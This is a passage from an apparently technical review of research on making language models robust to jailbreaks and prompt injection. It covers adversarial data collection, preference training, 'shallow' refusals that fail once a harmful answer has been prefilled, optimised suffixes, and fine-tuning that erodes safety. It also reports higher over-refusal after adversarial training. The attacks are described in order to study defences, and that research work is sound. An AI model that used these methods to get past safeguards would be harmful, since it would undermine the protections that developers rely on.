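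The workers' incentives are a likely explanation. They could see what the model got right, and they stopped asking about it. In matching sets of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT. The successful attacks therefore included too few questions about dates, which real users would still ask.

Keeping only the successful attacks made the problem worse. When Kaushik and colleagues instead took a random sample of everything the BERT attackers had written, including failed attempts, BERT scored 30.3% on BioASQ. This complicates the advice to train only on confirmed failures, which Zheng and colleagues follow in their automated pipeline. Nie and colleagues found confirmed failures more valuable than unchecked examples, but their adversarial test sets consisted entirely of confirmed failures, and some unchecked examples may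 have had wrong labels.

The attacks did less harm when they were added to an existing set of 23,100 ordinary questions, but they still did some. On SearchQA, another of the twelve sets, BERT scored 11.3% when trained on the existing questions alone. Adding successful attacks lowered the score to 8.7%, while adding the same number of new ordinary questions raised it to 13.6%.

### Twenty rounds against a changing model

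In the randomised experiment, workers attacked a model that the researchers never retrained. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of continuing the process for 20 rounds. To make that many rounds affordable, the researchers used only ten passages and a two-way version of natural language inference, in which a statement either follows from the passage or does not. They ran three conditions side by side: no model, a fixed model, and a model retrained after every round. Workers wrote 550 examples per round in each condition, and a round took about a day.

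The main test consisted of nearly 1,000 examples about the same ten passages, written by researchers who were not trying to fool a model. Data collected with no model gave the highest accuracy for the first four rounds, but the order later reversed. After 20 rounds, the model trained on attacks against the updated target reached 84.4% accuracy, with 26% fewer errors than the model trained on data collected with no model. The model trained on attacks against the fixed target scored between the two. All the differences were statistically significant. People scored 93.2%.

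A simple formula shows what updating changes. Let $\theta_t$ be the model's parameters at the start of round $t$, and let $A(\theta_t)$ be the examples that people write while attacking that model. The training set then grows in one of two ways:

$$D_{t+1}=D_t\cup A(\theta_0)\quad\text{(fixed model)}\qquad D_{t+1}=D_t\cup A(\theta_t)\quad\text{(updated model)}$$

With a fixed model, a trick that earns workers a bonus in the first round still earns one in the twentieth, so they have little reason to look for another. The share of examples that fooled the fixed model stayed roughly constant. When the model is updated, training on a trick can stop that trick from working, which pushes workers to find new ones. The share of examples that fooled the updated model fell, and the sentences became steadily more complex. In effect, the workers carry out the inner maximisation of the min-max objective.

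The collected data differed accordingly:

| | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples left after checking | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
| Similarity to the closest other example | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Accuracy of a different model trained on the data | 83.1% | 84.6% | 85.8% |

The similarity measure, which rises with shared wording, was slightly higher for attacks on the fixed model than for ordinary examples. It was lowest for attacks on the updated model, which were the most varied. These attacks also produced the best training data, even though this set had the fewest examples left after checking. The advantage carried over to ALBERT, a model the workers had never attacked, although the gap was smaller (last row).

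These results conflict less with those of Kaushik and colleagues than they first appear to, because Wallace and colleagues would also have found ordinary data superior if they had stopped after four rounds. The number of examples per passage may matter as much as the number of rounds. Kaushik and colleagues' randomised study had about three questions per passage in its BERT training set. Wallace and colleagues, who used only ten passages, had collected about 220 examples per passage in each condition by the end of round four, and close to 700 checked examples remained at the end. Adversarial data may overtake ordinary data only once a model has seen the common cases many times, and no developer could collect examples that densely for everything people ask an assistant.

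The choice of test explains another part of the disagreement. After twenty rounds of attack, Wallace and colleagues found their gain on new statements about the same ten passages used in training. On two tests with other passages, the models from all three conditions scored about the same as the starting model, so the attacks had not noticeably improved inference in general. The poor results in the randomised study also came from tests whose passages and questions differed in kind from the training data.

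Adversarial examples took workers longer to write and check, and cost about twice as much as ordinary ones. Wallace and colleagues still considered them better value in the long run, because accuracy with ordinary data levelled off early. Automated attackers make frequent updates cheaper. The argument for attacking a recently updated model also applies to repeated rounds of preference training, such as Llama 3's.

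### Measuring the time to the next failure

Unlike these experiments, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) gave live attackers equal time against models trained with and without adversarial data. The study, carried out at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether adversarial training could make a failure extremely rare. The system continued short stories one sentence at a time, and a classifier had to block any continuation that introduced an injury.

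The researchers trained the classifier on three kinds of attacks. Contractors wrote the first set by hand, GPT-3 paraphrased those attacks to make the second, and contractors wrote the third with a software tool. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The attacks replaced an equal number of ordinary story snippets, so the training set stayed at 166,210 examples, about 11% of them attacks.

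They also set a very cautious threshold for the classifier, blocking any continuation that scored above roughly 0.2%. This rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets, but the story generator could produce another continuation, so readers rated the filtered stories about as highly as unfiltered ones.

On ordinary stories, adversarial training made no measurable difference. Among 100,033 test snippets, 2,447 contained an injury, and the classifier missed two both before and after the training. That is too few failures to distinguish a good classifier from a slightly better one, but the time contractors needed to find a new failure did differ. The table gives average times, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

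| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

For the tool-assisted attacks, the researchers rotated contractors between classifiers without telling them which one they were attacking. Other people then confirmed that the submitted snippets really described injuries. The average time is the total time spent attacking divided by the number of failures found. If one attempt takes $\tau$ minutes on average and succeeds with probability $p$, the average time per failure is

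$$T=\frac{\tau}{p}$$

The attack success rate per attempt estimates only $p$. If attackers responded to a stronger model by spending twice as long planning each attempt, and succeeded as often as before, the success rate would not change but $T$ would double. Time-to-failure includes the work of finding new attacks, which a success rate on stored attacks leaves out. It also gives a rough idea of how much effort an attacker needs. Eight hours with the tool would yield about 37 failures against the original classifier and about 18 against the retrained one.

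The doubling was real progress, but ordinary contractors could still break the retrained classifier in under an hour. Better attack tools could also cancel much of the gain. A contractor with the tool needed 26 minutes to break the retrained classifier, only slightly longer than an unaided contractor had needed to break the original.

In tests on stored attacks, the final classifier resisted most of those that had fooled earlier versions. The attacks that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions. These results suggest that training had removed some weaknesses without creating many new ones. Ziegler and colleagues also found that tool-assisted attacks took longer to produce with each kind of attack they added to the training data, including handwritten ones. Some protection therefore carried over between ways of writing attacks, although all the attacks targeted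 the same narrow task.

Time-to-failure does not measure how bad the failure is. When one researcher rated a small sample without knowing which classifier each snippet had fooled, the retrained classifier's failures seemed milder. The worst failure in the sample for the original classifier made clear that a character had lost a hand, while the worst for the retrained classifier only hinted that someone's father had died earlier. But contractors tended to submit borderline cases, and when the researchers used the tool themselves, they found snippets with direct injuries that the classifier still let through. The 26-minute average is how long those contractors took with that tool, and attackers with better strategies might find worse failures faster.

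## Does it work better than one round of preference training?

The experiments with human attackers compared different training data for the same kind of model. Developers of AI assistants have to compare many curation cycles with the preference training they already do, which is harder.

Comparisons with one round of preference training usually mix three choices: which prompts go into the data, which objective the training uses, and how often the developer repeats it. Developers can combine these freely, since attacks can go into preference data as easily as into fine-tuning data, and preference training can run once or every week. If a model trained on six rounds of attacks beats a model that had one round of ordinary preference training, the improvement may come from the attacks or from the repetition.

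### How far the preference loss reaches

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The loss for each such triple is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\,\big[g(y_w)-g(y_l)\big],\qquad g(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ under the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is its probability under a frozen copy from before the training. The gain $g(y)$ is how much training has raised the log probability of $y$. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A larger constant $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the frozen copy. The margin $m$ measures how much training has favoured the preferred response over the rejected one. At the start the two models are identical,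 so $m=0$.

Each training step moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Only prompts from the data appear in this expression. The model's answer to some other prompt $x'$ changes only because both prompts use the same parameters. After a small step of size $\eta$, the log probability of a response $y$ to $x'$ has changed by roughly

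$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x')\cdot\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The dot product is large if the parameter changes that help with $x$ also help with $x'$, as they probably do when $x'$ is a light rewording of $x$. It can be close to zero if $x'$ hides the same request inside a story or a long conversation. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ also shrinks as training succeeds, from 0.5 at the start to about 0.05 when $m$ reaches 3. Once the model has learned the pairs in the data, further training on them changes it little, even if it still handles $x'$ badly.

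Supervised fine-tuning has the same limitation, because its loss also covers only the prompts in the data. For example, the WildTeaming model trained only on plain requests still answered most disguised ones. Under either objective, a developer who wants to train a model directly against some kind of attack has to include examples of it in the data.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

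Even for a prompt in the data, the loss can become small without changing much of the model's behaviour. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens:

$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Training can therefore produce a large margin just by making the first one or two tokens of the rejected response very unlikely. After that, $\sigma(-m)$ is nearly zero, so the later tokens get almost no further training. The resulting model rarely begins a harmful answer but may readily continue one that has already been started.

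In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found this weakness in the chat models of the time and called it shallow safety alignment. They compared each chat model's predictions with those of the pretrained model it came from, at each token of harmful answers. The predictions differed much more at the first few tokens than at later ones. The researchers also made the pretrained Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, begin its answers with a short refusal. Its share of harmful answers to 330 test requests fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%, because text that opens with a refusal usually goes on refusing.

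When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content for 42.1% of requests. When they supplied 40 tokens, it did so for 57.0%.

According to Qi and colleagues, neither fine-tuning on human-written responses nor reinforcement learning from human feedback teaches a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write responses for fine-tuning do not write answers that start helping with a crime and then stop. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model scores responses that the language model wrote itself. A model that has learned to refuse immediately almost never writes a harmful opening, so it gets no practice in recovering from one.

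The researchers supplied that practice with what they call safety recovery examples. Each one contains a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and a refusal $r$. The loss covers only the refusal:

$$-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,\,h_{\le k})$$

Half the time $k$ was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. When $k$ is above zero, the text reads oddly because it breaks off mid-instruction and turns into an apology. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 of these triples, mixed with harmless requests and the model's own original answers. The table gives attack success rates per harmful request.

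| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, same 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, same 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

An optimised suffix is a string of tokens that a search program finds and adds to the request. AdvBench is an older set of harmful requests. The examples worked best against the attack they imitate, but they also helped against the others and reduced general usefulness only a little. This experiment varied the examples and kept the supervised fine-tuning objective. However, the model in the "before" column had no extra training, so some of the gain may come from the additional ordinary refusals.

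Preference training can also reach later tokens if it is run differently. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a curriculum that introduces training examples in stages. Between positions 20 and 100 of an unsafe response, the curriculum suppressed the unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO, averaged over three models. The shallowness common in preference training is therefore avoidable.

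*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds that even deep into a harmful response, models often carry an internal signal that the text is harmful. The researchers could barely detect this signal at the tokens the model was writing. But when they inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, the model's internal state at that point clearly distinguished harmful from harmless text, and the distinction was clearer in longer responses. In such cases, the model already has the signal, but safety training has failed to connect it to what the model writes next.

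### The same attacks with a different objective

Prompt injection allows a cleaner test of the training objective, because a program can build the examples without human judgement. *StruQ* (2024) put the trusted instruction and the outside material in separate marked fields and fine-tuned a model to follow only the trusted instruction. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) used the same data but replaced the fine-tuning loss with DPO.

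In one example, the instruction asks for a Python function, and the material describes the task of checking whether a number is prime. The program has added a question about whether dinosaurs exist, taken from elsewhere in the dataset. The preferred response is the function, and the rejected response is the answer about dinosaurs. StruQ trains only on the function, with the loss $-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$. SecAlign also makes the answer about dinosaurs less likely.

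The second part would add little for an image classifier with ten classes, because raising the probability of the correct class leaves less for the other nine. But a language model with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens can write $V^L$ different responses of length $L$. Raising the probability of one response can lower that of many others while hardly affecting the one the attacker wants. In tests with Llama-7B, the average log probability of the rejected response fell to about −140 with StruQ and to about −300 with SecAlign.

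The next table shows the highest success rate among three optimised attacks, as a share of 208 tasks. Neither defence's training included such attacks.

| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

In a separate test of data size, SecAlign trained on a fifth of the examples had a lower attack success rate than StruQ trained on all of them, so the choice of objective mattered more here than a fivefold increase in data.

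On a larger benchmark with 9,100 different injections, those at the end of the material succeeded 0.1% of the time against StruQ and 6.5% against SecAlign, but StruQ was much less useful. It scored 18.9 for usefulness and SecAlign scored 46.6, where 50 means as good as the undefended model. The StruQ model had also become worse at following the legitimate instruction, and a model that follows few instructions is hard to hijack.

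The objective may not explain the whole difference between the two methods, because Chen and colleagues saved memory by using DPO to train only added weights, which made up less than 0.5% of the total. Results also varied among preference objectives. When they trained Llama-7B on the same pairs with three of them, one optimised attack succeeded 9%, 15% and 34% of the time.

SecAlign is a single round of preference training on data that includes adversarial prompts, all generated before training starts. Its results support combining such prompts with a preference objective, but they cannot show whether repeating the process would help. Regenerating optimised attacks during training was too slow to try, since the strongest search took over 30 minutes per example.

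### The same objective with different examples

SecAlign's data caused a serious problem when used to train a larger model. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied the original recipe to Llama-3.3-70B and tested the resulting model on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant carries out tasks with software tools. With no attack present, the share of tasks the model completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%.

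One cause was that SecAlign had always put the injections at the end of the material, so the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the user's request comes last, after a long message from the application. In one test, a user asked a model trained with injections only at the end to read a landlord's notices and adjust the rent payment, and the model returned an empty answer.

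The researchers kept DPO but changed the examples in two ways. They moved about half of the injections to the beginning of the material, and they replaced the old target responses with responses from the undefended model. The preferred response was that model's answer to the user's task without an injection, and the rejected response was its answer to the injected question alone. All rows below use DPO on Llama-3.3-70B. The last column is the attack success rate on InjecAgent, which tests whether injections trigger unwanted tool calls.

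| Position of injections | Source of responses | AgentDojo tasks completed | InjecAgent attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| End only | The model itself | 15.5% | 0% |
| Varied | The model itself | 84.5% | 0.5% |
| Varied | An older OpenAI model | 15.5% | 2.4% |
| Varied | GPT-5 | 57.7% | 28.5% |

Varying the position while keeping the older OpenAI model's responses did not help, nor did using the model's own responses with a fixed position. The model completed only 15.5% of the tasks in both cases. Training on GPT-5's responses gave a weaker defence than training on Llama-3.3-70B's, even though GPT-5 is a much stronger model. Chen and colleagues think that responses in another model's style divert training towards copying that style. A fair comparison must therefore hold the responses fixed, along with the prompts, the objective and the repetition.

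The rise above the original 59.8% is specific to this Llama model, which originally tended to get stuck in loops or fail to produce a usable tool call. On Qwen3.6-27B, the share of tasks completed fell slightly, from 89.7% to 87.6%, while the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 26.7% to 2.2%.

The better examples helped much less against an optimised attack. When the researchers ran a gradient-based search against each 70B model, it succeeded on 53.8% of tasks with SecAlign and 47.1% with Meta-SecAlign. On an 8B model, the rates were 28.8% and 20.7%. The new data mostly restored the model's usefulness, and an attacker with full access could still break the 70B model about half the time.

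### Models that refuse well but break easily

Evidence on jailbreaks also seems, at first, to favour preference training. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) optimised triggers, which are suffixes each meant to make a model answer many different harmful requests. Six of their 13 main models had gone through preference training for safety, and triggers optimised on other models barely increased the harmful answers these six gave.

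The researchers then attacked some models directly, including several that had learned safety from supervised fine-tuning alone. After 100 steps of the search, triggers raised the share of harmful answers by at least 40 percentage points on the fine-tuned models. On two preference-trained models, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β, the increase was still zero.

One model was a pretrained Llama 2 fine-tuned on answers from Llama2-7B-Chat. On five ordinary safety benchmarks, it gave harmful answers less often on average than the preference-trained Starling model. But the search found triggers that broke it within the first few steps. It had learned Llama2-7B-Chat's refusals but not its robustness, and a developer who tested only plain harmful requests would have missed this weakness.

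This result is evidence against simply ranking fine-tuning on safety examples above preference training. But the models also differed in their data, and several of the preference-trained ones had undergone extensive human red-teaming, so the result does not show that the training objective made the difference. In the study's one controlled test, Meade and colleagues trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same dataset, once with fine-tuning and once with DPO. Attacks broke both versions about equally fast. The researchers suspect that the model was too small, or the data too limited, for DPO to work well.

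The fine-tuned models had mostly learned from general conversations and plain safety demonstrations, so the study provides little evidence about fine-tuning on collected jailbreaks. The zero also makes Llama2-7B-Chat look more secure than it was, since Qi and colleagues broke it on 65.6% of AdvBench requests with a different set-up.

### Generated attacks inside preference training

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, kept DPO fixed and varied both the prompts and the repetition. They started from Anthropic's public preference data on harmlessness. In each round, an attacker model writes eight rewrites of a prompt, and each rewrite $x'$ gets a score:

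$$R(x')=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{def}}(y_l\mid x')}{\pi_{\text{def}}(y_w\mid x')}-\alpha\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x')}$$

The first term is high when the rewrite makes the model under training, $\pi_{\text{def}}$, favour the rejected response. The second subtracts part of the rewrite's effect on the original model, so the score emphasises weaknesses of the current model. The highest-scoring rewrite replaces the original prompt in the preference triple, while the two responses stay the same. The attacker also trains with DPO, on pairs of its own best and worst rewrites. These steps approximate the min-max objective, using a search over eight candidates for the inner maximum.

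The table shows results for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The first three columns give attack success rates per harmful request, and the last gives the over-refusal rate on 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| Training | Plain requests | Rewritten by a model | Optimised suffix | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.25% | 46.25% | 67.50% | 20.00% |
| DPO on the original prompts | 32.50% | 33.00% | 58.75% | 29.33% |
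| Preference training with shifted embeddings | 33.75% | 27.50% | 53.75% | 28.67% |
| DPO with a fixed attacker | 31.25% | 30.50% | 55.00% | 31.56% |
| DPO with a retrained attacker | 11.25% | 16.00% | 41.25% | 40.89% |

Training on rewrites from a fixed attacker was hardly better than training on the original prompts. Nearly all the gain came when the attacker kept training against the current model, which matches what Wallace and colleagues found with human attackers and a regularly updated target. The preference version of Xhonneux and colleagues' embedding method (third row) also did only slightly better than plain DPO in this test.

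But the over-refusal rate doubled, so some of the improvement on the attack tests may come from the model refusing more requests of every kind. The algorithm selects rewrites by score alone, so it may also have paired refusals with some rewritten requests that were no longer harmful.

Wang and colleagues found much smaller gains on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most attacks. The attack success rate for plain requests fell from 7.50% to 6.25%, the same as with DPO on the original prompts. For optimised suffixes, it fell from 16.25% to 13.75%. The only large drop, from 17.50% to 6.25%, was for rewrites based on examples of earlier successful attacks.

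GPT-4o also judged whether each trained model's answers were less harmful than the original Mistral model's. The new method won 83.33% of these comparisons and DPO won 71.67%, a difference of seven prompts out of 60. Changing only $\alpha$ moved the new method's win rate between 65.00% and 83.33%, with no clear pattern. The attack success rates are therefore better evidence than these win rates.

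### Preference training in several rounds

Developers were repeating preference training well before these experiments. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic updated its reward models and assistant about once a week with new human comparisons. Those comparisons mainly concerned helpfulness, so the paper shows that frequent rounds are practical, but not that they prevent attacks.

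*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to answering this question. Meta trained five successive versions of its chat model with human feedback and fed its red teams' findings back into training. It measured robustness as the number of prompts per person per hour that drew a response violating its rules. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this number fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several iterations. On average, each new candidate model also resisted 90% of the prompts that had drawn violations from earlier models.

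The fourfold increase in time is larger than the doubling that Ziegler and colleagues measured for their classifier. But they had contractors attack both versions without knowing which was which, while Meta compared successive exercises during development. The 90% figure covers only known attacks. Meta also changed several things between versions and did not put a comparison model through the same rounds without the red-team prompts. The figures show that repeated preference training and red-teaming can make a model harder to break, but not how much of the improvement came from the attacks in the data.

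### Wear from later fine-tuning

Repetition may also be necessary just to keep what earlier training achieved. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary datasets with no harmful content. Its share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after training on conversation summaries, 15.4% after database queries and 3.3% after mathematics problems. Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, a Google model, never exceeded 2.9% after the same training, so the damage depends heavily on the model.

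Much of the damage to Llama occurred in the first few tokens of its responses. Qi and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty that mainly kept the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's. With this penalty, 3.2% of answers were harmful after training on the summaries, instead of 23.4%, and the summaries were almost as good.

In a newer study, *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2026) found a far smaller loss of resistance to attack after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on six datasets and attacked each resulting model with three kinds of automatically optimised prompt. The table gives the average attack success rate per harmful request.

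| Fine-tuning data | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.8% |
| General instructions | 20.4% |
| Electrical engineering | 20.0% |
| Law | 21.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 21.7% |
| Harmful answers, first set | 42.5% |
| Harmful answers, second set | 61.7% |

All four ordinary datasets raised the rate, but only by 1.2 to 2.9 percentage points. The published rates are all consistent with 80 test requests per attack. If that was the number used, there were three more failures in 240 attempts with the engineering data and seven more with the legal data. The harmful data clearly had an effect. The differences for the ordinary datasets could easily be chance, although the rate never fell for any dataset or attack, which hints at a real effect.

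Pandey and colleagues also looked for features of the data that predict the damage, and found that attacks succeeded more often when the responses in the data were more toxic. But they used only six datasets, two of them deliberately harmful, so this correlation may reflect little more than the difference between those two and the other four. They also found that scores on general benchmarks barely moved, and that this was true of most of the tests even after harmful fine-tuning. A developer who checked only whether the model still worked would therefore not notice that it had become easier to attack.

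When later training weakens a model's safety behavior, the developer can repeat safety training after each new stage, but it cannot do this for a copy that a customer fine-tunes elsewhere. This is one reason for the interest in adding safety examples to pretraining data.

### The comparison that is still missing

None of these studies directly compares repeated adversarial training with repeated ordinary preference training. A full test would train eight versions of one model, covering every combination of ordinary or adversarial prompts, supervised fine-tuning or preference training, and one round or several. Each version would get the same number of examples, responses from the same source and the same amount of computing. Attackers who had not seen the training data would then spend equal time attacking each one, and researchers would compare versions with similar over-refusal rates.

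Wang and colleagues come closest to testing this, but every version in their study learned from the same stored pairs of responses. No version received fresh judgements of its current answers to ordinary prompts, as models do in the kind of repeated preference training Meta used, and none learned from the same generated attacks through supervised fine-tuning. Their models also had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and *Meta-SecAlign* shows that a recipe that looked safe at that size can fail badly on a larger model.

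## What changes when the examples enter pretraining?

Several research groups have put safety examples into the pretraining text, in the hope that whatever a model learns there will survive later fine-tuning.

Hardly any of this work uses adversarial examples in the strict sense, which would mean searching for attacks on the half-trained model and training on the results. Instead, the researchers rewrote harmful web pages, explained why something was harmful, or turned the pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses. One obstacle is that a jailbreak works by getting past a model's refusal, and a model partway through ordinary pretraining has not yet learned to refuse. The evidence is therefore about early exposure to harmful material and bears only indirectly on jailbreaks and prompt injections.

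Pretraining also uses an example differently. For a document with tokens $z_1,\dots,z_n$, the pretraining loss covers every token, while the loss in supervised fine-tuning covers only the response $y$ to an input $x$:

$$\underbrace{-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\pi_\theta(z_t\mid z_{<t})}_{\text{pretraining}}\qquad\qquad\underbrace{-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}_{\text{fine-tuning}}$$

Adding a recorded failure to the pretraining text unchanged trains the model to write both the attack and the harmful answer. Developers have to rewrite the record so that all of it is safe to imitate, or mark the parts that are not.

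In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues tried a form of marking. They trained a model on text together with scores based on human preferences. Maini, Goyal and colleagues note in *Safety Pretraining* (2025) that this produced less toxic models than fine-tuning did, at about 100 million parameters.

### Rewriting, refusing and tagging

Maini and colleagues used both rewriting and marking in models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite text that scored 1 to 3, keeping the facts but explaining the harm. For example, a page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism. The researchers wanted every sentence to be safe even when read alone.

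The researchers turned text with scores of 4 and 5 into conversations in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely declines and explains why. They then had these conversations rewritten as articles about the ethics of each request, and called the articles moral education.

They also inserted a special token, the harm tag, at random positions in unsafe text, with the number of tags equal to 5% of the text's length. The model learns to predict the tag near harmful content, and a search method called SafeBeam uses these predictions during generation. SafeBeam develops several possible continuations at once. At each step, it calculates how likely the tag is to come next in each one, discards the half where the tag is most likely, and keeps the most probable of the rest.

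All the models then went through nearly the same supervised fine-tuning, which included collected jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, so the main difference between them was their pretraining text.

Before fine-tuning, the model with standard pretraining completed 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 11% for the safety-pretrained model. After safety fine-tuning, all the models refused the great majority of harmful requests, which hid most of the difference. The difference reappeared after benign fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The table gives the attack success rate per harmful request after that step.

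| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus harm tags | about 8% |

The test requests came from four standard benchmarks and had no optimised suffixes, so the table shows how well refusals survived later training but gives little information about resistance to jailbreaks. Part of the improvement in the last row probably comes from SafeBeam, which changes how the model generates text.

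The harm tags were the only part of the method that Maini and colleagues also tried introducing during fine-tuning. When they did this after standard pretraining, the attack success rate after the mathematics training was about 30%, almost four times the rate with tags in pretraining. But that model's pretraining also lacked the rewritten text, refusals and moral education, and the model was trained on far fewer tagged examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of timing. The same amount of material might work about as well if added later.

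### Starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of the text

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when the rewritten text, refusals and tags from *Safety Pretraining* entered the data. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. One model got the *Safety Pretraining* material from the start. Two others got it after training on safe text alone for the first 20% or 60% of the tokens, and a fourth trained on safe text throughout.

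The best starting point depended on whether the finished model generated its answers with standard decoding or SafeBeam. Standard decoding draws each token at random from the ten most probable ones.

| Test | Best start with standard decoding | Best start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, before fine-tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, after safety fine-tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
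| Harmful requests, after mathematics fine-tuning | about 20% | 0% |
| Optimised suffixes | no noticeable difference | 20% or 60% |

Only the last row tests adversarial examples in the strict sense. Under standard decoding, which is closer to how most assistants generate text, timing made no noticeable difference to how easily suffixes broke the model. Timing did matter with SafeBeam, but starting at 20% or 60% worked best, whereas starting immediately was best on every other SafeBeam test. An adaptive attacker could also weaken SafeBeam's search by looking for suffixes that keep the harm tag improbable.

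Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn language and general knowledge before safety material can teach it more than shallow rules. They also suggest that, for SafeBeam, an early start gives the model longer to learn what the tag means. The second explanation fits their finding that a simple classifier reading the models' internal states separated safe from harmful text more accurately when the material was introduced earlier, especially with tags. Yet under standard decoding, the model with the clearest separation was not the safest. *Any-Depth Alignment* also found that a model's internal states can distinguish harmful text from safe text even when its output is unsafe.

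The experiment changed the amount of safety material along with the timing. A model trains on the modified mixture for all 600 billion tokens if the mixture is introduced at 0% of training, for 480 billion if it is introduced at 20%, and for 240 billion at 60%. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that more material did not consistently make the models safer. That rules out the simplest explanation, that only quantity matters, but quantity and timing could still have opposite effects. A better test would insert the same number of safety tokens at different points.

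The published error bars for standard decoding come from repeatedly sampling answers from finished models. They do not show how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the pretraining, so small differences between the 20% and 60% starts are hard to interpret.

### Should developers show harmful text or remove it?

Both studies found that pretraining on safe text alone gave poor protection under standard decoding. It also seems to have reduced the models' knowledge. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, Sam and colleagues' safe-only model scored 6.0%, compared with 12.7% for the model that saw rewritten text from the start.

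*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) had already reported that filtering out toxic text made a model less likely to write it but also worse at recognising it. When a filter removed about 9% of one corpus, the model's scores for generating toxic text fell by 18.1% on average, while its scores for identifying it fell by only 1.0%.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that a model needs some exposure to toxic text in order to represent toxicity clearly. A language model stores many concepts in a limited number of internal dimensions, so concepts have to share directions. If $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, a vector of length one, its entanglement with the others is

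$$E_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

If a concept's entanglement is zero, a developer could suppress it without affecting any other concept, and if it is one, suppressing it would affect at least one other concept just as much. Li and colleagues trained a tiny model that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions, and varied how often some of the patterns appeared. Rare patterns were more entangled than common ones, and became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of them. If toxicity behaves the same way, filtering it out of the training text would make it harder to suppress later without damaging something else.

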